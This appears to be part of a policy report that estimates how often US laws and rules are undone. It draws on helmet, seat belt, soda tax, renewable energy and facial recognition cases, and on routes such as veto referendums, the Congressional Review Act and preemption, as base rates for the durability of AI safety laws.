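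Her account seems to conflict with Pew's finding that utilities rarely push for repeal once they have invested in complying, but both can be true because utilities differ. Duke could recover its costs from customers and was content with the law, while Ohio's FirstEnergy owned old plants that were losing money. A state can also keep its standard but make wind and solar farms harder to build. Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* (2026) lists Missouri, which still has a standard, among the states doing this.

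### Motorcycle helmets

States repealed helmet laws far faster. From 1967, states had to require all motorcyclists to wear helmets to qualify for certain federal highway safety funds. By 1975 all but three states had complied, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices. Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013) notes that Michigan had already repealed its law once, in 1968. In 1976 states persuaded Congress to end the financial penalties, and motorcyclists' groups pressed legislatures to drop the laws.

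By 1979, 27 states had either repealed their helmet laws or limited them to riders under 18, according to TR News, a transportation research magazine. That is 57% of the 47 states with laws in 1975, and a hazard of roughly 25% a year. Iowa repealed its universal law in 1976 and has no helmet law today, while Kansas weakened its law the same year and still requires helmets for riders under 18, according to the association's *Motorcyclists*. In the terms used for other laws, Iowa's was "abolished" and Kansas's was "replaced by a weaker law". Most motorcyclists are adults, so limiting a law to minors removes the requirement for nearly everyone it covered.

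Motorcycle deaths rose 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. More people riding probably explains some of the increase, but the deaths alarmed members of Congress and gave supporters of the laws a strong argument. At least six of the 27 states later restored a universal helmet law: Louisiana, Oregon, Nebraska, Texas, Washington and Maryland. Texas and Nebraska have since repealed theirs again, so whether a state counts as having repealed its law can depend on whether the count is made in 1979 or 1992.

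Congress created a second, weaker set of incentives in 1991 and repealed them in 1995. The number of universal helmet laws fell after each repeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety*. The second fall was much smaller. Of the 25 states with universal laws in 1995, six (24%) had repealed them by 2003, a little over 3% a year. Arkansas and Texas were first, in 1997, and Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000) evaluated their repeals for the federal government.

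The difference between 25% and 3% a year suggests that the federal penalty mattered more than the strength of the motorcyclists' campaign. Many states had passed their first helmet laws for the money and had little reason to keep them without it. Most of the 25 laws in force in 1995 had either survived the repeals of the 1970s or been restored voluntarily before the new incentives existed. Today 17 states and the District of Columbia require helmets for all riders.

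### Seat belts

In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. By the end of 1986, 26 states had passed one and voters had repealed two, according to Time magazine. The vote for repeal was 53% to 47% in Massachusetts, and in Nebraska it passed by only 720 votes out of more than 500,000. The other 24 laws remained, so only 8% of the laws were repealed, but voters rejected both of the laws they were asked to repeal in November 1986.

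Unusually, a powerful industry supported the laws. The federal government planned to make carmakers install air bags unless states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts by 1989. Carmakers therefore had a strong financial reason to defend the laws, and they paid for expensive campaigns in both states. Their main opponent in Massachusetts was a talk radio host, Jerry Williams, and Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law* recounts his victory.

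Polls had suggested that the Massachusetts law would survive. In a survey of 1,046 adults that summer, 61% said they would vote to keep it. The study *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* reached 80% of them again after the vote and found that 15% of the law's supporters had switched sides, compared with 4% of its opponents. If everyone else in the summer survey was an opponent, this switching would have reduced support to about 53%, still enough to keep the law. The study also found more opposition in households that had refused to answer the first survey, which would help explain the remaining six-point gap between that estimate and the 47% who voted to keep the law.

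Both states later brought their laws back. Nebraska's legislature took up a bill covering seat belts and helmets in 1992, and the new belt requirement started in 1993. During the floor debate, senators discussed which parts of the bill another referendum could remove (Nebraska Legislature, 1992). Massachusetts passed a new law in 1994. As Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Seat Belt Law Referendum, Question 2 (1994)* describes, opponents forced a second referendum that November, but this time voters kept the law. Every state except New Hampshire now requires adults to wear seat belts.

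Both laws were repealed, but the repeals lasted six or seven years. A count that ended in 1986 would record both laws as abolished, while one based only on today's laws would miss the repeals.

### Taxes on sugary drinks

In 2014, Berkeley, California, adopted the first tax on sugary drinks of the kind that big cities later passed. The beverage industry had already defeated scores of similar proposals elsewhere. By the end of 2017, seven other places had adopted such a tax: Philadelphia; Cook County, which includes Chicago; Boulder; Seattle; and the California cities of Albany, Oakland and San Francisco. Only Cook County has repealed its tax.

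Cook County's commissioners narrowly approved a tax of one cent an ounce on sweetened beverages in November 2016, mainly because of a budget gap, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From Philly to Chicago's Cook County, a string of soda taxes*. The tax began in August 2017 and added 68 cents to the price of a two-liter bottle. Shoppers were angry, and some filed class-action lawsuits against retailers over how they collected the tax, which BCLP's *Cook County Retailers Cheer Repeal of Soda Tax That Spurred Class-Action Lawsuits* (2017) discusses. The American Beverage Association, the industry's trade group, funded a "Can the Tax" coalition. In October the commissioners voted 15 to 2 for repeal, according to diaTribe's *Illinois' Cook County (Including Chicago) Votes to Repeal Tax on Sweetened Beverages*, and the tax ended on December 1.

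Philadelphia's tax was higher, at 1.5 cents an ounce, and faced a similar campaign. In an industry-commissioned poll of nearly 1,600 voters in September 2017, 62% supported repeal. The city council still showed no interest in repealing the tax, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chicago area cans soda tax in win for beverage industry* (2017). The industry and local businesses also sued, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the tax in 2018.

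One of the eight taxes (13%) was repealed. Together, the taxes had been in force for about 68 years by the end of 2026, so the repeal rate was about 1.5% per tax per year.

The industry had more success stopping new taxes. In 2018 drinks companies financed a California ballot measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise taxes of any kind. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to ban new local taxes on groceries, including sugary drinks, through 2030. The ban left the four existing California taxes in place, so it doesn't appear in a count of repeals. But it kept other cities in the state from adopting such taxes until 2024, when Santa Cruz did so after a court had struck down the penalty for cities that broke the ban. Opponents can therefore succeed even when few laws are repealed, if they care more about stopping a policy from spreading than about removing it where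 it exists.

### Police facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. By May 2021 nearly two dozen cities and at least seven states had limited government use of the technology, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021). These about 30 laws ranged from complete bans to limits on a single use, such as Oregon's 2017 law on police body cameras.

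Two of the 30 were reversed in 2022. Virginia replaced its ban on local police use a year after approving it. New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020, following the protests over the murder of George Floyd, but in July 2022 the city council let police use the technology again to investigate crimes. The new ordinance kept some restrictions, including a requirement for an approved policy on its use, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Both laws count as "replaced by a weaker law", so the share undone is about 7%.

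A rise in violent crime helped the opponents of these bans. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reported that homicides in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and that companies developing the technology had increased their lobbying. Crime also rose in many other cities with bans, but most of those cities kept their bans, so rising crime can't be the whole explanation.

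Opponents can end a temporary law more easily, because its supporters need a new majority to keep it. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was temporary, and the state senate failed to make it permanent, according to CPO Magazine. It expired at the end of 2022. The law ran for its full planned term, so this wasn't a repeal, but the ban stopped applying to police just as it would have after one. Including this case would raise the share undone to 10%.

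The same news story named Virginia, New Orleans and California as the places where bans were under threat, and all three bans ended within eight months. Failed attempts probably got less coverage, so these cases don't show that every attack succeeds.

New bans also became rare. About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Narrower rules became more common, and 15 states had laws limiting police use by the end of 2024, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025). That is about twice as many as in 2021, so the reversals in Virginia and New Orleans were part of a shift from banning the technology to regulating it.

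### What made helmet laws different?

The table counts a law as undone if it was abolished, disabled or replaced by a weaker one. It leaves out laws that were only weakened, such as Ohio's renewable standard.

| Family and period | Laws | Known to be attacked | Undone | Share undone | Restored later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable electricity standards, 2012–2026 | 31 | 21 | 5, one in dispute | 16% | None |
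| Helmet laws, 1976–1979 | 47 | Not recorded | 27 | 57% | At least 6 |
| Seat belt laws, 1984–1986 | 26 | 2 | 2 | 8% | Both |
| Sugary drinks taxes, 2014–2026 | 8 | At least 2 | 1 | 13% | None |
| Limits on facial recognition, 2019–2022 | About 30 | At least 3 | 2 | 7% | None |

In four of the five families, opponents undid between 7% and 16% of the laws. These rates are similar partly by coincidence, because they cover periods ranging from about two years to almost fourteen.

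Helmet laws stand out even after allowing for time. Seat belt laws are the most useful comparison, because they also make people protect themselves on the road and also provoked complaints about personal freedom. Seat belt laws were not repealed in large numbers, which suggests that such complaints were not enough to get helmet laws repealed. The main difference is that states passed helmet laws to avoid losing federal money, and Congress removed that threat from every state at once. Helmet laws also affected a small group who cared intensely about them, while most voters didn't ride motorcycles and had little reason to defend the laws, but this was equally true after 1995, when repeals were much slower.

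The 57% is therefore a poor base rate for laws that states adopt on their own initiative. It's a better guide to what happens when a law depends on outside pressure and that pressure ends, as it did for British Columbia's carbon tax in 2025.

### Which family is most like regulation of a concentrated industry?

Renewable electricity standards are the closest match to AI safety laws, since they place duties on a limited number of large companies that employ lobbyists in every state capital. Helmet and seat belt laws regulate individuals, and facial recognition bans regulate the police. Most people never deal with renewable electricity standards directly. Barbose estimates that compliance costs about 5% of the average electricity bill, which few customers would notice as a separate charge.

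The comparison is imperfect, and the differences probably made the standards safer. Regulated utilities can usually pass their costs on to customers, so many had little to gain from repeal. The standards also created business for wind and solar companies, which then defended them. A law that costs an industry money it can't recover, and that enriches no other industry, would have neither advantage. The 16% repeal rate is also uncertain. Five repeals among 31 laws give a 95% interval of about 5% to 34%, which doesn't account for the same groups having campaigned in many states.

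The opposition to drinks taxes more closely resembles what such a law might face. A few companies dominate the soft drink market, they oppose these taxes almost everywhere, and their trade association can move money to whichever city is voting next. But the taxes were much more visible to shoppers than most regulation, which helped the repeal campaign in Cook County. Eight taxes are also too few to show how often this kind of opponent wins, since one repeal among them is compatible with a true repeal rate anywhere from under 1% to just over 50%.

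## How much does the legal route of attack matter?

Opponents ended the Massachusetts seat belt law with a popular vote, while opponents of Kansas's renewable electricity standard needed a majority of the legislature to end it. Each route has its own steps, deadlines and odds. Published success rates also cover different stages of the process. If one attack in ten reaches a final vote and opponents win six in ten of those votes, 6% of attacks succeed, but a count of final votes alone gives a success rate of 60%. Most of the available counts begin late in the process, so they overstate how often attacks succeed.

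### Veto referendums

Twenty-three US states allow veto referendums, for which opponents of a new law must first collect signatures by a deadline. In California, opponents have 90 days from enactment to get an official title for their petition, print it, gather the signatures and file them, according to the California Secretary of State. Missouri required at least 106,384 signatures for the 2026 ballot, spread over six of its eight congressional districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Of 25 veto referendums, Missouri voters have upheld the targeted legislation only*. A simple majority of voters then decides whether the law stands.

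Between 1906 and 2024, 530 laws faced such a vote, and voters repealed 344 of them, or 65%, according to Ballotpedia's *List of veto referendum ballot measures*. At least three more votes followed in 2026:

- Oregon voters rejected an increase in the state gas tax, a result that OPB's *La Grande’s gas tax defeat echoes Oregon’s rejection of state transportation funding* (2026) mentions.
- Missouri voters rejected a new congressional map, as Rosenbaum (2026), in *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A*, reported.
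- Massachusetts voters kept a 2024 gun law, according to Stateside's *Selected State Ballot Measures Overview and Results*.

These three results leave the share at 65%. It was somewhat lower from 2000 to 2024, when voters repealed 42 of 72 laws (58%). Tax laws have lost more often than others, in 61 of 83 votes (73%) since 1906.

Voters may be more likely to keep laws that regulate business. Excluding taxes and social insurance, about ten of the 72 laws since 2000 placed new limits or duties on businesses. Voters kept six: California's bans on flavored tobacco and plastic bags, South Dakota's smoking ban, Ohio's cap on interest for short-term loans, Washington's penalties for insurers that unreasonably deny claims, and Montana's restrictions on medical marijuana. They repealed four, all in California: one that replaced cash bail, one that required employers to provide health insurance, and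 two that concerned lawsuits against insurers. Ten cases are too few for a firm rate, but they don't suggest that industries win more often than other opponents.

Only laws with strong opponents reach the ballot, because collecting the signatures takes a lot of money or a large membership. Ballotpedia's *State Ballot Measure Monthly* (2026) counts an average of about six veto referendums in each even-numbered year from 2010 to 2024. If the 23 states pass 10,000 laws in two years, a plausible round number, voters repeal about 4 of them. The 65% repeal rate applies only to laws whose opponents collected enough signatures.

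Opponents of a law can gain from a referendum even if they lose the vote. In 2014 California passed a law that would have banned large stores from giving out thin plastic bags starting in July 2015. Bag manufacturers paid for a petition that suspended the law until the next general election, in November 2016. Voters then upheld the law by about 53% to 47% and it took effect at once, but the manufacturers had gained about 16 months of sales.

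Ohio public employees opposed a March 2011 state law that limited collective bargaining for about 350,000 of them. Unions and their allies gathered nearly 1.3 million signatures for a referendum, more than five times the number required. Voters rejected the law that November, by about 62% to 38%, before it took effect.

Legislators can sometimes block a referendum in advance. California exempts urgent laws and tax levies. In the mid-1930s, Colorado's bill drafters began adding a "safety clause" to most bills, which declared them necessary for public peace, health or safety and so exempted them from referendums. Colorado voters had decided 13 veto referendums by 1932 but did not decide another until 2020, according to the dates in Ballotpedia's *How many veto referendums have there been in Colorado*. States also differ in whether a challenged law is in force before the vote. In Maine, a successful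 petition suspends a law that has not yet taken effect, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Maine Laws Suspended by People's Veto*. In Massachusetts, the governor declared the 2024 gun law an emergency measure, so it stayed in force for the two years before voters upheld it.

Switzerland has a similar procedure for national laws. Opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and a majority of those voting then decides whether the law stands. Swiss voters have rejected roughly two-fifths of the laws challenged this way since 1874, and opponents have challenged fewer than a tenth of the laws they could have. The rejection rate may be lower because the signature threshold is lower. Fifty thousand signatures is only about 1% of Swiss voters, so a fairly weak opposition can force a vote and then lose it.

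After the deadline for a veto referendum passes, opponents in some states can still propose a repeal by initiative, as they did with Washington's Initiative 2117.

### The Congressional Review Act

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that put US laws into effect, and Congress can overturn a rule without changing the law itself. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives members 60 legislative days after an agency submits a rule to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Both chambers must pass the resolution and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto.

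Two features make the act powerful, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. The Senate can pass a resolution by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Afterward, the agency can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it.

Presidents seldom agree to repeal their own agencies' rules, so the act matters mainly after the presidency changes party. A new Congress gets a fresh 60 days to review rules that the previous administration finished in its last months. Nearly all the repeals have therefore come in the first year of a new president's term.

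| Year | Rules repealed | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 | 15 | Donald Trump |
| 2018 | 1 | Donald Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Joe Biden |
| 2025, to December 11 | 22 | Donald Trump |
| **Total** | **42** | |

Presidents have signed 42 Congressional Review Act resolutions repealing agency rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every* (2025). They vetoed another 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, so 71% of the 59 resolutions sent to a president succeeded.

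The rates are much lower when counted from an earlier stage of the process. According to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, members of Congress had introduced more than 500 resolutions by March 2025, and Congress had overturned only 20 rules by the start of that year, or about 4%. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules over the same period, and Congress has overturned about 0.04% of them, even including the 2025 repeals.

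Congress has recently begun to apply the act to older decisions. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists a plan for managing the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska that the Interior Department had approved in April 2022. Congress could still overturn the plan more than three years later because the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had determined that it was a rule under the act. The 60-day window therefore protects an older rule only if the agency submitted it to Congress at the time. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the effort to widen the act's reach showed no sign of slowing. The long-run average of 0.04% is probably too low for the current Congress.

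### Rescission by a new administration

An administration that has missed the deadline, or lacks the votes in Congress, can have an agency rescind its own rule. The agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the important ones and issue a final rule. Congress doesn't have to vote, but the agency may have to defend its decision in court.

An agency that changes a policy must show that it knows it is doing so, that the statute allows the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. The Supreme Court applied this kind of test in 1983, when it ruled against the government's attempt to drop a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts. The agency had earlier found that air bags saved lives at a reasonable cost, and it had not explained why it was abandoning them.

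*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) tracked 278 challenges to agency actions under Trump's first administration. Each had ended by January 2021, either with a court decision or because the agency gave up. Agencies won 65, or 23%. They won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation, or 16%, counting any action that reduced regulatory requirements as deregulation. They won least often, 6% of the time, when they tried only to delay a rule.

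Inexperience doesn't seem to explain these losses, since the success rate did not improve steadily over the four years. Hostile judges don't fully explain them either. Agencies won 45% of decided cases before judges appointed by Republicans and 16% before judges appointed by Democrats, and even 45% is well below the roughly 70% that earlier studies found for agencies in general. Davis Noll points to a difficulty that any administration would face. Many of the rules came with an official analysis showing that their benefits exceeded their costs, so an agency that wanted to remove one had to justify giving up those benefits.

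Opponents don't challenge every rescission, so courts stop a smaller share of all rescissions than of challenged ones. Brookings' *Trump’s deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* compared 19 challenged actions with at least 143 significant deregulatory actions that the administration had pursued by then. The administration had won only one of the 19 challenges, or about 5%, but courts had stopped only about 18 of the 143 actions, or 13%. Challengers had probably gone after the weakest actions first, as the article notes, and some of the others would have been hard to challenge.

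Trump's second administration has also lost often in district court. It lost 26 of 27 rulings in May 2025, and between two-thirds and three-quarters earlier in the year, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025). However, those rulings covered every kind of government action, and higher courts can reverse them, so the figures don't show how often the administration ultimately loses when it rescinds a rule.

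### Ten years of net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, without slowing some sites or favoring others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose five members decide by majority vote, has adopted, repealed and restored them as control of the commission changed:

- In 2015 a Democratic majority adopted the rules. It did so by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, a category that the commission can regulate more strictly.
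- In 2017 a Republican majority voted to repeal them. An appeals court upheld most of the repeal two years later.
- In April 2024 a Democratic majority voted 3 to 2 to bring them back, as TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Strikes Down FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules* recounts.
- In July 2024, ten days before most of the new rules would have taken effect, an appeals court suspended them. In January 2025 it struck them down by 3 votes to 0, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

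The rules were in force for only about three of these ten years, from June 2015 to June 2018. Congress never changed the underlying statute, but three votes on the commission were enough to reverse the policy each time.

The 2025 ruling will be harder to reverse. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which let the two parties defend opposite readings of the same statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* attributes the different result to that decision. The appeals court decided for itself what the statute meant and found that the FCC had misread it, so a future commission that wants the rules back will probably need a new law. The industry's victory is not complete, however, because California's own net neutrality law, passed in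 2018, still applies there.

Net neutrality is an extreme case, since most rules don't change with every administration. As with the seat belt laws, the coded outcome depends on when the count ends. The rules would be coded "intact" if it ended in 2016 and "abolished" if it ended in 2018, and they were restored in May 2024.

### Executive orders

Executive orders are the easiest to remove, because a president can revoke an earlier order by signing a new one. Yet presidents have revoked only about 25% of them. If the average order has existed for 40 years, the chance of revocation is about 0.7% a year.

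Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, argues that how long an executive order lasts depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on later changes in the political environment. However, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data happened at once in 1986, when Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Excluding them weakens Thrower's main results and lowers the share of orders that presidents have revoked from about 25% to 19%. Many revocations therefore had nothing to do with opposition, and many surviving orders probably last because nobody objects to them.

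Orders are at more risk when the presidency changes party. *Between Two Fires*, another study of executive orders, reports how many of a predecessor's orders recent presidents revoked on taking office. Dividing by the number each predecessor had signed gives these shares:

| New president | Orders revoked | Predecessor's total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 25 | 364 | 7% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 | 291 | 3% |
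| Donald Trump, 2017 | 11 | 276 | 4% |

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI. Biden had signed about 160 executive orders, so even allowing for the memoranda among the 78, the share revoked was several times higher than in the earlier transitions. A long-run average is therefore a poor guide to whether an order will survive when the next president has campaigned against it.

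### Preemption

Preemption lets an industry replace many local fights with one. A state legislature passes an ordinary bill by majority vote, the governor signs it, and conflicting city rules stop applying across the state.

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft were unusually successful with this approach. They began operating in US cities around 2012, and many cities responded with rules on licenses, fees and drivers' background checks. Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014, and 48 states had one by June 2017, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Some of these laws dealt only with insurance. The National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report by a workers' rights group, counted 41 states (82%) that had taken away some or all local power over the companies in about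 four years.

Opponents who fail to undo a law by one route can still succeed by another, as happened in Austin, Texas. In December 2015 the city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning for a local ballot measure to replace the requirement, but voters rejected it in May 2016 by about 56% to 44%. Both companies then stopped operating in the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode Austin's rules, and the companies returned.

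The 82% is the share of states that acted, not the share of local rules they overrode. Some of the 41 states may have had no strict city rules to remove, and nobody has matched the state laws to a full list of local ones. The state laws also didn't always remove all local control. OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation* notes that they usually left airports, local traffic and parking rules alone, and that a few exempted large cities. Illinois only barred cities from regulating the companies less strictly than the state did. Most states also set some requirements of their own, so a typical city rule counts as "replaced by a weaker law" rather than "disabled".

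Ride-hailing companies probably had more success with preemption than most industries would. They had millions of satisfied customers, and their main competitors also had an interest in the local rules. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy, a free-market group, argues that taxi interests had tried to use local government to keep ride-hailing companies out. An industry with fewer supportive customers would find it harder to persuade 41 legislatures, although California's drinks companies won a similar ban on new local taxes.

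A later legislature can also undo preemption. In 1999 Colorado barred its cities from setting higher minimum wages, and in 2019 it repealed the ban, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Preemption Map Data*. Congress can preempt state laws too, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal override of state AI laws is harder to pass than a state override of city rules.

### Lawsuits

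A lawsuit needs to persuade only a majority of the judges hearing it. The best documented success rate is for challenges to federal agency actions. Davis Noll reviews studies going back several decades in which agencies won about 70% of the time, so challengers won about 30%. Richard Pierce's review of ten such studies found success rates between 64% and 81% for agencies, or 19% to 36% for challengers.

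These studies generally leave out lawsuits that judges dismissed without deciding whether the agency had followed the law, so counting every lawsuit filed would put the challengers' success rate below 30%. But most of the studies predate *Loper Bright*, and challengers may win more often now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The 30% figure also doesn't apply to laws passed by a legislature. Judges reviewing an agency's rule usually ask whether Congress authorized it and whether the agency explained it properly. A state legislature doesn't have to meet either test. Courts strike down its laws for other reasons, such as a conflict with the Constitution or federal law, and there is no comparable count of how often they strike down laws regulating an industry.

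### Which routes work best?

The table gives the most useful rate for each route.

| Route | Who has to agree | Rate | Measured among |
|---|---|---|---|
| State preemption of city rules | Legislature and governor | 82% | States, for ride-hailing |
| Congressional Review Act | Both chambers and the president | 71% | Resolutions that reached a president |
| Veto referendum | A majority of voters | 65% | Laws that reached the ballot |
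| Lawsuit against an agency | Judges | About 30% | Challenges that courts decided |
| Revoking an executive order | The president | About 25% | All orders, over many decades |
| Rescinding an agency rule | The agency, then judges if someone sues | 16% | Deregulation cases, 2017–2021 |

These rates can't be used to rank the routes by danger, because they cover different kinds of cases. Executive orders rank below agency rules struck down by Congress only because the 25% includes thousands of orders that no president wanted to revoke. A new president who does want to revoke an order is almost certain to succeed. The 16% for rescission covers only cases that someone took to court, and most of the administration's deregulatory actions were unchallenged or still undecided when Brookings counted them.

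Opponents can seldom choose among all six routes, since most work against only one kind of target. For a recent federal rule, the Congressional Review Act is the strongest option if the president's party controls both chambers. It requires little more than a bare majority, and it blocks similar rules later. Agencies can rescind a rule of any age, but rescission takes longer, often fails in court, and can be reversed by the next administration. For city rules, preemption has the best record, at least where the industry is popular.

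The routes of attack are hardest to rank for state laws. Opponents won 65% of veto referendums but succeeded with only 3 (7.5%) of the 40 bills to weaken renewable electricity standards that the Center for the New Energy Economy counted. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the bills include hopeless ones, while the referendums exclude every petition that failed to gather enough signatures. If only one petition in eight had qualified, opponents would have won about 8% of the referendums they attempted, almost the same rate as for bills. Without a count of failed petitions, we can't say that referendums are more dangerous to a state law than bills are, only that a law is in serious danger once a referendum on it has qualified for the ballot.

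## Why do some laws survive a repeal campaign?

In July 2025, one US budget law ended the tax credits for buying electric cars and raised the tax credit for building chip factories. Donald Trump had attacked both subsidies, and companies in many Republican districts benefited from both. Political scientists explain such differences in outcome by the state of the party in power, who gains and loses from a law, and how much attention it gets.

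### The party in power

Congress finds it harder to repeal a law than to pass one, partly because a repeal gives members little to bargain over. Ragusa adds that a party treats the laws it has passed as part of its reputation. Its members will defend even a flawed law, because its repeal would give the other party a victory.

These obstacles are always present, so they can't explain why repeals come in bursts, mostly when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. No government publication lists repeals, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, compiled the major ones since 1877 from newspapers and reference books, then modeled how long laws last. They argue that a party builds up a backlog of laws it wants to repeal during its years out of power, and that unity lets its leaders act on it.

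They also found that each condition strengthens the other's effect. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after decades mostly in the minority, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal, according to the model. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

Controlling the presidency as well mattered less than one might expect. The Republican majorities of the late 1990s repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare program and much of the Glass–Steagall banking law while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president. Ragusa and Birkhead also found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed.

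The main weakness of this theory is that it predicts when Congress will repeal laws better than which laws it will repeal. Its evidence also depends on a few Congresses, since parties seldom return to power after a long time out of it. And the theory relies on members' votes to measure party unity, but leaders who avoid votes on divisive bills make their party look more united than it is. *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020) attributes the failure to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 to Republican disagreement over it, but nobody could be sure how deep the disagreement was until the repeal bills failed.

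### Who loses from a law, and who defends it?

Patashnik's *Countermobilization* examines why some laws provoke lasting opposition in the first place. According to Patashnik, opponents need a motive, the means and an opportunity. The motive usually comes from the law's design, because people organize when they think a law will take away something substantial. The means are money, members and an existing organization. Opportunities are plentiful in the United States, where a group that loses in Congress can try the courts, the agencies or the states.

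Patashnik studied policies that provoked no backlash as well as those that did. Health care, trade and gun control policies provoked one, but the bailout of savings and loan associations did not, and neither did allowing people with felony drug convictions to receive welfare benefits. Including both kinds of policy avoids the mistake of attributing repeals to features that surviving laws also have.

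*Limiting Policy Backlash* argues that laws with widely spread benefits are vulnerable because the people they help may have little reason or ability to organize, while those who pay for them often have both. A safety law is an extreme case, since nobody can identify the people who avoided an accident because of it.

In a review of Patashnik's book, the political scientist Mallory SoRelle asks whether his definition of backlash is so broad that it includes ordinary interest-group politics. She would consider limiting it to cases where people feel they are losing status. A larger problem for forecasting is that a group's motive and means are much easier to recognize after it has organized. The theory is also better at explaining why campaigns form than why they win.

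### Beneficiaries or inattention?

The usual explanation for a law's survival is entrenchment. People fight harder to keep a benefit than they did to get it, and companies that have spent money to comply with a law may prefer to keep it, as many utilities did with renewable electricity standards.

Freitas-Groff found no sign in his study of close referendums that policies built their own support, so he credits their survival to fading attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and the policy stays because nobody gets around to repealing it.

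But most of the policies he studied were probably not under attack, and inattention protects a law only until someone campaigns against it. Fading attention may explain why most laws last, but it explains much less about why some survive a serious repeal campaign. The best evidence for entrenchment is that the risk of repeal falls as laws age, but fading attention would produce the same pattern. A better test would be a law with many beneficiaries and determined opponents, and the United States had two such laws in 2025.

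### A forecast for two laws

The CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act both became law in August 2022. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for chip factories, $11 billion for research, and a tax credit for factory construction. The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) quotes an estimate that these credits were worth up to $730 billion over ten years.

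In early 2025, Ragusa gave both laws a good chance of surviving the new Congress. He thought they were too young to be entrenched but would be protected because companies such as Intel stood to lose billions, the subsidies divided Republicans, and much of the money was going to Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked the Speaker not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely", and Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 who might oppose full repeal. Ragusa's theory also treats a recent return from a long time in the minority as a condition for major repeals, and the Republicans did not meet it.

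### What happened to the clean energy credits

Congress cut the credits less than six months later. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes the changes in two parts. Leaving out older fuel credits that had expired in 2024, the outcomes were:

| What Congress did | Credits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | New, used and commercial electric vehicles; vehicle chargers; home solar and similar equipment; home efficiency improvements; efficient new homes | 7 |
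| Cut | Clean electricity production; clean electricity investment; manufacturing of clean energy parts; hydrogen | 4 |
| Kept with little change | Two older credits for renewable power; existing nuclear plants; grants of credits to clean energy factories | 4 |
| Expanded | Carbon capture; clean fuels | 2 |

Congress ended 7 of the 17 credits (41%) and cut 4 more, so 11 (65%) were ended or cut. Ending the three vehicle credits alone will save about $190 billion through 2034, according to figures reported by the Congressional Research Service. The act is still law, including its drug price provisions, so it counts as "weakened or postponed". Ragusa correctly predicted that Congress would not repeal the act outright, but he also expected any repeals to be relatively minor.

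The forecast went wrong partly because Congress cut the credits in a huge budget bill rather than in a separate vote. The bill also extended tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, and savings from the credits helped pay for the rest. A budget bill gives members much more to bargain over than a standalone repeal does. Congress ended the penalty for going without health insurance in the same way in 2017. Bundling also makes it harder for members to defend a local subsidy, because they have to hold up their party's main bill to do it.

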